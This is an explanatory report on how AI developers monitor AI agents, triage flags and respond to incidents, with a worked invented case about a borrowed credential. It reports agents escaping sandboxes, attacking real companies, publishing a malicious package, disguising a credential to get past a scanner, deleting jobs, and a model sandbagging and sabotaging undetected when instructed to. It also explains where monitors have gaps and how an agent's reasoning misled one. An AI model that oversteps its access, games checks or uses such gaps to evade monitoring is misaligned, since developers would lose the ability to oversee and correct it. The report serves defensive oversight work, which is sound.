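# From Monitor Flag to Confirmed Incident: How AI Developers Escalate Suspected Misbehaviour by AI Agents

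## The steps between a monitor's flag and a declared incident

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a code repository, so that it can act over many steps with little supervision. An agent asked to fix a broken program may read files, run commands, check the results and try other approaches for hours or, with the newest models, days. The full record of a run, called its trajectory, consists of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, every tool call and every result. A large developer's agents produce more trajectories than its staff could read, so developers use software called a monitor, often another AI model, to read them. When something in a trajectory looks suspicious, the monitor attaches a flag, which records a suspicion that no person has yet judged.

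Developers monitor agents well before releasing them. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies more on monitors and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during training, when staff know least about how a model will behave. Agents that employees use for real work pose a different problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that agents used in research have substantial access to tools, computing power and internal infrastructure.

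Monitoring was weakest during testing. Evaluators who measure hacking ability need models with reduced safeguards, and they run tasks that reward persistence many thousands of times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this combination as unusually likely to produce trouble. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running during the internal test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

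### Eight decisions

After a monitor flags an agent's behaviour, a person or program still has to decide whether to investigate, whether to alert anyone, whether to stop the agent and whether the event counts as an incident.

| Decision | Who or what decides, and on what evidence | Cost of needless caution | Cost of missing a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: does this look suspicious? | The monitor, from the agent's reasoning, commands and results | Reviewers' time | Nobody opens the trajectory |
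| Triage: how urgent and how plausible is the flag? | A second AI reviewer or an analyst, from the flagged passage and the agent's task | An expert reads an innocent run | The flag joins a closed pile while the agent works on |
| Page: must an on-call person answer at once? | A severity rule or the analyst, from the likely harm and whether the agent is still running | Someone loses sleep and trusts the next page less | The response waits until morning |
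| Audit: what did the agent do? | A person, from the whole trajectory and from logs that the agent could not alter | Engineers repair a fault that does not exist | A real case enters the records as a false alarm |
| Pause: should the activity stop for now? | Software, the user, a responder or, for a whole training run, senior staff, sometimes from the flag alone | Lost work and idle computers | The agent carries on during the inquiry |
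| Declaration: is this formally an incident? | Whoever holds that authority, from the audit and written criteria | Staff drop other work for a trifle | The event has no owner and the response plan never starts |
| Containment: what will stop it spreading? | Responders, from what the agent touched and what access it still holds | Revoked credentials break services that people need | Access outlives the run that obtained it |
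| Restart: is it safe to resume? | Senior leadership, from tests of the repair and of the monitors | Delay | The same failure a second time |

The number of cases falls quickly between monitoring and a declared incident. In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported, OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately probing the system. It produced no alerts at the highest level, which the company reserves for rare and grave cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden plan. Reviewers therefore have to recognise a real case when nearly all the others turn out to be nothing.

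A responder can start reviewing a flag within minutes. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) adds that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward, on its most capable models while it strengthened containment. These timings come from OpenAI itself and cover the traffic it guards most closely. The same flag might wait overnight outside frontier training, where OpenAI's alerts reach human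 responders only in working hours, according to Diario TI.

Developers also do not always make the decisions in the table's order, and two systems interrupt the agent before any person has confirmed a problem. The classifier that Anthropic built for its tests after the summer's incidents blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a human. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's monitor for long-running agents, which can pause a session and prompt the user to take a closer look. The user may let the agent continue if the monitor was wrong.

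Pausing an agent quickly matters because its failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Participants gave this warning at a 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A short pause is usually a small disruption by comparison. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less. Its design also lets the user decide whether to continue. The user knows the task best but also most wants it finished.

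### A credential the agent was not given

The following case is invented, but its central act is not: OpenAI has found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

An engineer at an AI developer asks an internal coding agent to repair a nightly job that copies test results into a storage folder, and goes home. The agent's account doesn't have permission to open the folder, but the agent finds another team's key in an old script and tries it on the storage system. Each step looks innocent on its own, because reading old scripts is part of the job and the job requires access to the folder. OpenAI saw the same pattern in a real trajectory, in which a model got around a scanner that had blocked its use of a credential. The model's steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome that no one would have approved.

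The monitor, which reads the trajectory as a whole, finds no sign that the engineer granted this key and flags the run at 23:10. A second AI model triages the flag. It rates the flag as urgent because the task description contains no permission to use the key and the agent is still running, and the system pages the on-call responder. She cannot yet tell whether anyone allowed this, but she pauses the session because at worst the engineer loses a night's run, whereas the key may open much more than one folder. She then begins the audit by reading the trajectory from the start, checking the storage system's own log to see what the key opened, and writing to the team that owns it.

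Perhaps the other team's lead replies that he lent the engineer the key last week for this repair, and the engineer's work ticket, which the monitor never had access to, confirms it. The flag was a false alarm. The responder lets the agent continue and notes why the monitor erred, and nobody declares an incident.

Or perhaps nobody gave permission, but the key had expired in the spring and the storage system refused it. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly published guidance for AI developers that covers such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order tells them to, as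 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The team has little to contain, but it still has to remove the key from the script and ask why the agent tried it, since the next key the agent finds may work.

In the worst version, the key works, nobody authorised its use, and the log shows that the agent copied several hundred of the other team's files. The agencies would call this a control incident if the agent's uninstructed actions were significant and compromised the operator's rules or safeguards, whether explicit or implicit. Because implicit rules count, the definition could apply even though the engineer never told the agent not to borrow keys. People could still disagree about whether copying a folder of test results is significant. The agencies advise developers to settle their criteria and severity scores in advance, but they also list severity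 scoring among the areas that need future work, so for now each developer sets its own threshold.

If the event crosses that line, someone with the authority declares an incident. The declaration assigns an owner and starts the response plan. Responders revoke the key, end any other session that holds it and trace where the files went. They also have to keep the evidence. The agencies want developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Containment cannot always undo what happened. When an OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted a result to a public code site, against its instructions, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it.

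Restarting the agent is a separate decision. The agencies advise first checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and resuming only once senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists leadership's satisfaction with the risk among the preparations for any run.

### Misuse, breach and misbehaviour

The same line in the storage log could have a different cause. If the engineer had told the agent to take the key, knowing that he had no right to it, the event would be misuse, because a person did wrong using the agent. If an outsider had planted instructions in the old script for any agent that read it to use the key and send the files elsewhere, which is known as prompt injection, the event would be a security breach. Misbehaviour is an action by the AI system itself outside what its developer or user authorised,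 whatever its motive.

The definition leaves out motive because an agent can cause harm whatever its motive. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts because it misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications.

NIST, NSA and CISA draw a similar line between cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, and control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. But if an attacker induced the action, the agencies count it as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes from the perspective of the companies that agents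 may harm and calls this a blind spot. He has a point about the first hour, because at 23:10 the responder sees only a key in use and cannot wait to learn who prompted the agent before she stops the run. The distinction is useful afterwards because the repairs differ. The developer needs to protect the agent against hostile text if an instruction was injected, but needs to work on the model and its permissions if the agent took the key unprompted.

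Most companies have an obvious owner for misuse and breaches, but they may not have one for misbehaviour by the developer's own model. Security teams look for intruders and stolen accounts, and here there is no intruder because the company started the process itself. Alignment teams, who study whether models do what people intend, want to know why the agent did it, which can take weeks to work out and doesn't require anyone to revoke a key immediately. Each team can reasonably think the case belongs to the other. A security response aims to close off access, whereas an alignment inquiry may end in a publication, like the six reports of unexpected behaviour that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026.

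Developers have recognised that an incident can involve both security and alignment. Anthropic describes its summer incidents as a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment: the models may have explained away signs that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its first five months of monitoring, OpenAI sent moderate alerts to members of both a safety oversight team and a security response team. Its newer system, described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), runs from automated screening to human response and uses separate AI investigators for security and alignment. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape or unauthorised access. The alignment investigator, in Diario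 TI's summary, looks for behaviour worth studying. This division makes sense for clear cases, but the borrowed key is harder to place because one folder of test results may look too minor for the security investigator and too ordinary for the alignment investigator.

Government guidance may make a similar distinction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering devoting one part of its revised incident guidance to cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a second part to misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Both parts would cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers without being instructed to.

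### If the model may be seeking to do harm

Monitors have so far found little that looks like deliberate malice. OpenAI's March figures contained no alerts at the top level, and Anthropic's preliminary findings point to recklessness and motivated reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with a hidden aim would have reason to keep its trajectory unremarkable. Developers who want to be safe in that case have to assume that some model will at some point try to cause damage, and ask what a flag would do to stop it.

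A flag does nothing by itself. The agent in the invented case still holds the key at 23:11, and if nobody reads the flag until nine the next morning, the monitor will have recorded how the files left without stopping it. Automatic blocking gives people time to respond, but a model pursuing a goal can try another route, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

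Ending the one session would not be enough either. Other sessions may be running on the same weights, so an audit that confirms deliberate harm in one of them is evidence about all of them. The fitting response is then to withdraw the model from use or halt its training, which a responder at night may have no authority to do. OpenAI, for example, uses flags from training when it decides whether to continue, modify or pause a run. When its long-running model kept finding ways past its limits, OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. It restored limited access only after rebuilding the safeguards and replaying a small set of the earlier situations against them. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

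## What a monitor flags and what it does at once

A flag identifies part of an agent's activity and includes an estimate of how serious it is, along with evidence for whoever reads the flag next. Developers handle each of these differently, and their choices largely determine what a responder can do when the flag arrives.

A monitor may flag a single action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, here permitted and forbidden) checks each command before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. Other monitors flag a whole trajectory, as OpenAI's does for long-running agents. Monitors can also flag network or identity activity, such as a connection to an address outside the test environment or a login to an account that isn't the agent's own. Network flags need little interpretation, so they are easy to produce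 in bulk. Anthropic relied on this in the summer of 2026, when it searched its records for past escapes. The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then read.

Responders should be able to use a severity rating to decide how fast to move, but an action that failed is hard to rate. OpenAI has described some of the misbehaviour that its rebuilt monitor missed in a replay of old situations. In one case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and looked for it on other machines without a good reason. It also tried to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In another case, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated the severity as low, which seems fair given the harm done but lenient given what the model might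 do next time.

The evidence matters most in cases like the borrowed key, where whether a command is innocent depends on what the engineer asked for. Anthropic therefore wants outside organisations that test its unreleased models to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. A hacking test involves hacking throughout, so a monitor needs the scope to distinguish permitted actions from misbehaviour.

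### Harmless steps, unauthorised results

The public code post that OpenAI had to withdraw shows why a monitor often needs to judge more than a single action. The company was testing its long-running model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which told entrants to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model's sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Anyone who saw only the last step would have seen an entrant following the contest's submission rules.

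The model met a similar obstacle in the credential case. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to the same problem from the system behind the evaluation. When the scanner blocked its access credential, the model disguised the credential. The scanner checked each action separately and found no match in the later ones. Someone reading the whole trajectory would almost certainly have noticed the evasion, because the model had said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner.

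OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the trajectory as it grows and assesses where the steps are leading. The company also retrained the model, because it had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Anthropic later measured something similar in Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. Researchers replayed a real incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. A rule stated at the start of a ten-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, and a monitor meant to enforce it has to intervene close to the action.

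### Review, pause or block

Reviewing transcripts after a run ends is the least demanding way to use a monitor. It never interrupts an agent, a false alarm takes up only a reader's time, and the developer can save computing power by reading a sample. But it can prevent misbehaviour only in later runs, and only if somebody looks soon. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its hacking tests this way, and the delay ran to months. The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July dated from April. Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident,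 by then about seven months old.

OpenAI's trajectory monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session so the user can decide how to proceed. Pausing doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the damage prevented depends on how early the monitor detects a problem developing. A false alarm stops work until the user answers, which might take a minute at midday but all night if the user has gone home. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect, since a user who cannot see what the agent has been doing has little basis for deciding.

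Anthropic's classifier for evaluations checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for anyone. This stops the action from doing damage, but a false alarm ends a legitimate run. Evaluators can tolerate losing one run among thousands, but an engineer would find it harder to accept losing a nightly repair job.

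Blocking raises a different problem in training, because a model might learn to evade the monitor instead of respecting the boundary. Before using the classifier in training, Anthropic modified it to avoid encouraging this. At the end of August, the company was still holding back some high-risk training environments until people could check them by hand or an updated classifier was ready.

Claude Code's auto mode falls between pausing and blocking. It refuses only the flagged action, tells the agent why and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, it prompts the user.

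Anthropic has tested several of these monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents from July. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise, built by an outside partner, in which it had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then recognised that its target was real and stopped.

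Anthropic says its new blocking classifier reliably catches this behaviour, but it built the classifier after the incidents and with them in mind. It also tested monitors it had designed for other purposes. One of these, auto mode, would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, whereas Mythos 5 often tried simple variations and was refused again. Auto mode would have refused only 7 per cent of the research model's actions, perhaps because auto mode is instructed to leave legitimate hacking exercises alone and this run looked unusually like one.

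The classifiers that block hacking requests to Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs almost at once. But they react to the opening instructions, so they would presumably have stopped every legitimate run of the same exercises too, which is why evaluators leave them off.

How fast a monitor must be depends on the run. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, after a long search for an email account and a phone number to register with. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a responder who opened a flag an hour late would probably still have had time to end the run before anything reached the public. After publication there was almost no time left, because outside systems soon installed the package and PyPI removed it within the hour. OpenAI's contest entry spread in the same way.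 Six successive record entries cited the method, including one from a Claude model that another company was testing.

### The runs that nobody watches

A monitor cannot flag a run it does not read, so a low number of flags is reassuring only if the monitor read most of the traffic. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the monitoring of the company's internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, condenses the appendix, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the appendix's rates. Anthropic uses two monitors. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the agent's model wrote, while the other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompts.

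| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
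| An extra sample of all traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

These rates apply to most internal users. The monitors look for serious violations of what the user wanted, deception, sabotage of the task, damage to security and attempts to escape observation. The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the other monitor flags, and about half of the text from agent software reaches it, according to ai.rud.is. Both monitors review actions after they have happened. A further stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and passes the most concerning actions to researchers, who examine about 50 trajectories a week by hand.

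Anthropic monitors agents most closely where they could do the most damage. This is a sensible use of computing power, but it makes the gaps in monitoring predictable. The company acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle work out some of these gaps. It also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which it leaves out of the public version of the report. When it asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these methods. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model that intended to exploit a weakness would not volunteer it.

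thezvi objects to leaving any zone completely safe. Anthropic excludes steps without a tool call, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous, but a model could use such a step to plan or to persuade its user. thezvi would prefer a small random chance of review for every output, however harmless it looks. This seems right, and it need not cost much, since even a tiny random sample would deprive a model of certainty about where nobody is looking.

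Gaps in coverage also leave investigators without evidence. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the report in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion alerted staff to the problem. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

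Outsiders have had only a partial view of the system. A staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. In October METR published a broader assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could not serve as a new test of the monitors.

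Both developers have widened their coverage since the summer. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents that run on its frontier models, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. OpenAI now monitors all customer use of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents this monitoring as parallel to the company's internal system and acknowledges that it takes significant computing power.

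### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of these monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between actions. Commands and results show what an agent did, but often not whether it misunderstood its instructions or knowingly circumvented them. The chain of thought can help settle this, sometimes before the agent acts. It can also be the only sign of a problem. Anthropic found that its offline monitor would have flagged the research model's run, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the commands or their results, perhaps because it is hard to tell from them that anyone was harmed.

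Reasoning of this kind is useful only as long as the model keeps writing down what drives its actions. If a developer trains on the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write acceptable thoughts and act as before. Anthropic works hard to avoid such training, but in the spring it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. OpenAI researchers had already warned about the problem. According to Gizmodo, several of them signed a 2025 paper arguing that chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

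OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it managed to underperform deliberately in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught by OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

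OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But to the extent that the monitor relies on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Because Astra's reasoning is less readable than Sol's, its lower flag count is weaker evidence of better behaviour.

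### A monitor with the agent's faults

A monitor may run on a model from the same developer as the agent's. Such models share much of their training, so whatever leads the agent to treat misbehaviour as acceptable may lead the monitor to do the same. Adding more monitors of the same kind would then help less than it appears to, because they would all tend to miss the same cases.

The Mythos 5 incident comes closest to testing this. Anthropic's offline monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this as evidence that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. So the failure came mostly from including the reasoning in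 the monitor's input, and much less from any inability of Opus 4.8 to recognise an attack.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were also better than the original at recognising evidence of real systems. When researchers showed them the results of the incident's commands one at a time, without the history of the run, the copies judged 79 per cent to be such evidence. During the incident, the original had clearly acknowledged such evidence at about 1 per cent of its actions. A monitor built on the same model might therefore catch what the agent explained away, as long as it did not also read the agent's explanation.

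But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, because without it they would probably have missed the research model's case. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, though this would use more computing power and produce more false alarms. It would also not fully answer the objection, because these results concern a fault that spread through text. If training had put the same fault into both the agent and the monitors, both monitors might miss it.

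Anthropic calls it concerning that biased reasoning can mislead monitors. It is working to make its offline monitoring more robust, and in the meantime it runs an additional classifier over internal traffic with instructions aimed at incidents like these. Its guidance for outside testers also allows monitors that apply fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. An agent's reasoning cannot affect a rule that reports every internet connection. OpenAI regards monitoring as a further layer of protection behind the model's own alignment. It concludes from Astra's results that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

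## False positives, missed cases and the budget for human review

People have to check what even an accurate monitor flags, and they can check very little. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 agent trajectories a week. Whether those 50 contain any misbehaviour depends partly on the monitor's accuracy, but often more on how rare misbehaviour is in the traffic.

### The same monitor on two sets of runs

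A monitor can miss a bad trajectory or flag a harmless one, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Its recall is the share of bad trajectories that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags. A reviewer who opens a flag wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged trajectories that are bad. Precision depends on the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all trajectories that are bad.

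Call the base rate p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Out of N trajectories, N × p are bad, and the monitor flags N × p × r of them. The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and the monitor flags N × (1 − p) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

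Two investigations from the summer of 2026 provide real base rates. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and at first reported three incidents. These involved six runs, or one in 23,501, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had far fewer runs, but more of them involved misbehaviour. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

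Suppose that both organisations had used a monitor with 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and that a person needed 30 minutes to check each flag.

| | Anthropic's runs | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Known bad runs | 6 | 10 |
| Base rate | 0.004% | 8.2% |
| Correct flags expected | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| False flags expected | 1,410 | 1.1 |
| Precision | 0.42% | 90% |
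| Time to check every flag | 708 hours | 5.5 hours |

A reviewer would find misbehaviour behind nine in ten of AISI's flags, but would open about 238 of Anthropic's flags for each bad run found, even though the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

The odds that a flagged run is bad are the odds before the flag multiplied by r / f, which is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a bad run as a harmless one. That ratio is 99 here. Anthropic's runs start at odds of 1 to 23,500, so the ratio would have to be 23,500 for half of all flags to be right.

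Checking flagged runs with a second monitor can raise precision further. If the second monitor kept 90 per cent of the bad runs among Anthropic's 1,416 flags and only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, about 76 flags would remain and precision would rise to 7 per cent. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading chain of thought, they may make the same mistakes, and the gain would be smaller.

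A 1 per cent false-positive rate is also hard to achieve because the runs are so long. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely had more than 2,000 actions. If a monitor judged each action separately and one false flag were enough to mark the run, it could wrongly flag only about one action in 200,000. Developers therefore can't review every run that contains a few flagged actions. Anthropic concludes, for instance, that the few flags its offline monitor raised on Claude Mythos 5's actions would probably not have exposed the PyPI incident.

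A narrower question can keep false alarms well below 1 per cent. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that a setting meant for internal use had switched off its biological-weapons filters for contractors, along with the logging of whatever the filters would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one chat in 111,000, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. The low number made human review feasible, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous chats the model missed. The search was for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by a model, but the reviewing problem is the same. Hacking tests are harder to search this way because permitted and forbidden work look so similar.

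### Bad runs cluster

The base rates in the table are less reliable than they look. The counts of six and ten include only the bad runs that investigators found. AISI also examined these 122 runs because an alarm had already gone off in one of them, so the rate across all its tests is presumably much lower.

This clustering is useful to reviewers. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from a single exercise. At AISI, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad (21 per cent), as was one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models had no bad runs in 44. Once a responder has confirmed one case, a flag on the same model doing the same task is much more likely to be right, even if the monitor's evidence is no stronger than before, so those runs should be reviewed first.

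Clustering also makes the ten runs weaker evidence about how often models misbehave. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Some of the ten runs therefore resulted partly from an earlier one, so there were fewer than ten independent failures.

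### How the audit budget sets the threshold

At half an hour per flag, one person would need about 18 working weeks to check the 1,416 flags in the example. At 50 flags a week, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers read trajectories, it would take more than six months. Half an hour may be too low an estimate. A reviewer can dismiss a flag based on a misread command in five minutes, but working out what happened in a run as long as those in Anthropic's incidents can take days.

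People can review every run if there are few enough. At half an hour each, one person could read AISI's 122 runs in 61 hours, and AISI did examine all of them, combining automated scanning with expert analysis. Reading Anthropic's 141,006 runs at the same pace would take one person about 35 years of full-time work, so a developer with that many runs has to choose which ones will go without human review.

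The developer makes this decision by setting a threshold. Many monitors can score how suspicious each run looks, and runs that score above the threshold become flags. Lowering the threshold flags more bad runs and many more harmless ones. The next table applies three thresholds to Anthropic's population. The error rates are invented, but with any monitor, raising the threshold lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

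| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Flags | Reading time | Bad runs found, of 6 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 99% | 1,416 | 708 hours | 5.9 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 80% | 146 | 73 hours | 4.8 | 3% |
| High | 0.01% | 50% | 17 | 9 hours | 3.0 | 18% |

A team with 75 hours for review would have to use the middle threshold and would probably miss one of the six. If managers cut the team to ten hours, it would have to use the high threshold and would miss half of them. But its precision would rise from 3 to 18 per cent, so a manager who looked only at precision would think the monitoring had improved.

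A developer can also use the table to judge whether its review budget is large enough. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 1.8 more bad runs, at about 36 hours of review each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds 1.1 more at about 560 hours each, or 14 weeks of one person's work. That is a lot of time to spend finding a run in which the agent tried an expired password, but it seems modest for a run like the worst of Opus 4.7's, in which the model took credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its production data. The developer cannot know in advance which kind it will find, but it can reserve the low threshold for agents that could do the most damage.

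### Delay near full capacity

A team with enough reviewers to get through a week's flags may still be slow to open an urgent one. Flags arrive irregularly, and reviewers who are busy most of the time have little spare time when many arrive at once.

The simplest mathematical model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one reviewer, who takes flags in the order they come. The flags arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. If λ flags arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear μ per hour, the mean wait before she opens a flag is:

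mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

If a reviewer is doing triage, not full audits, and needs five minutes per flag, she can handle 12 per hour (μ = 12). When 10 flags arrive per hour, she is busy 83 per cent of the time and the mean wait is 25 minutes. When 11.5 arrive, she is busy 96 per cent of the time and the mean wait is 115 minutes. This 15 per cent increase in flags more than quadruples the mean wait and raises the share of flags that wait over an hour from 11 to 58 per cent.

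Such an increase can occur without any change in how agents behave. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a revision to the monitor's instructions could cause it by raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 1.15 per cent. The consequences could be serious because harm can come quickly. If a monitor had flagged Mythos 5's upload to PyPI at once, a reviewer would have opened the flag while the package was still online under the shorter average wait, but only after PyPI had removed it under the longer one.

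A second reviewer would reduce the mean wait at 11.5 flags per hour from 115 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each reviewer would then be idle slightly more than half the time. This spare time makes a fast response possible, as it does for a fire brigade, though it may look wasteful in a budget.

A cheaper option is to review urgent flags first. If one flag per hour is urgent and the reviewer always takes it next, it waits about five minutes on average, while the others wait about 125 minutes instead of 115. This works only if triage identifies the urgent flag, and the borrowed key in the invented case might look minor until somebody checked what it gave access to.

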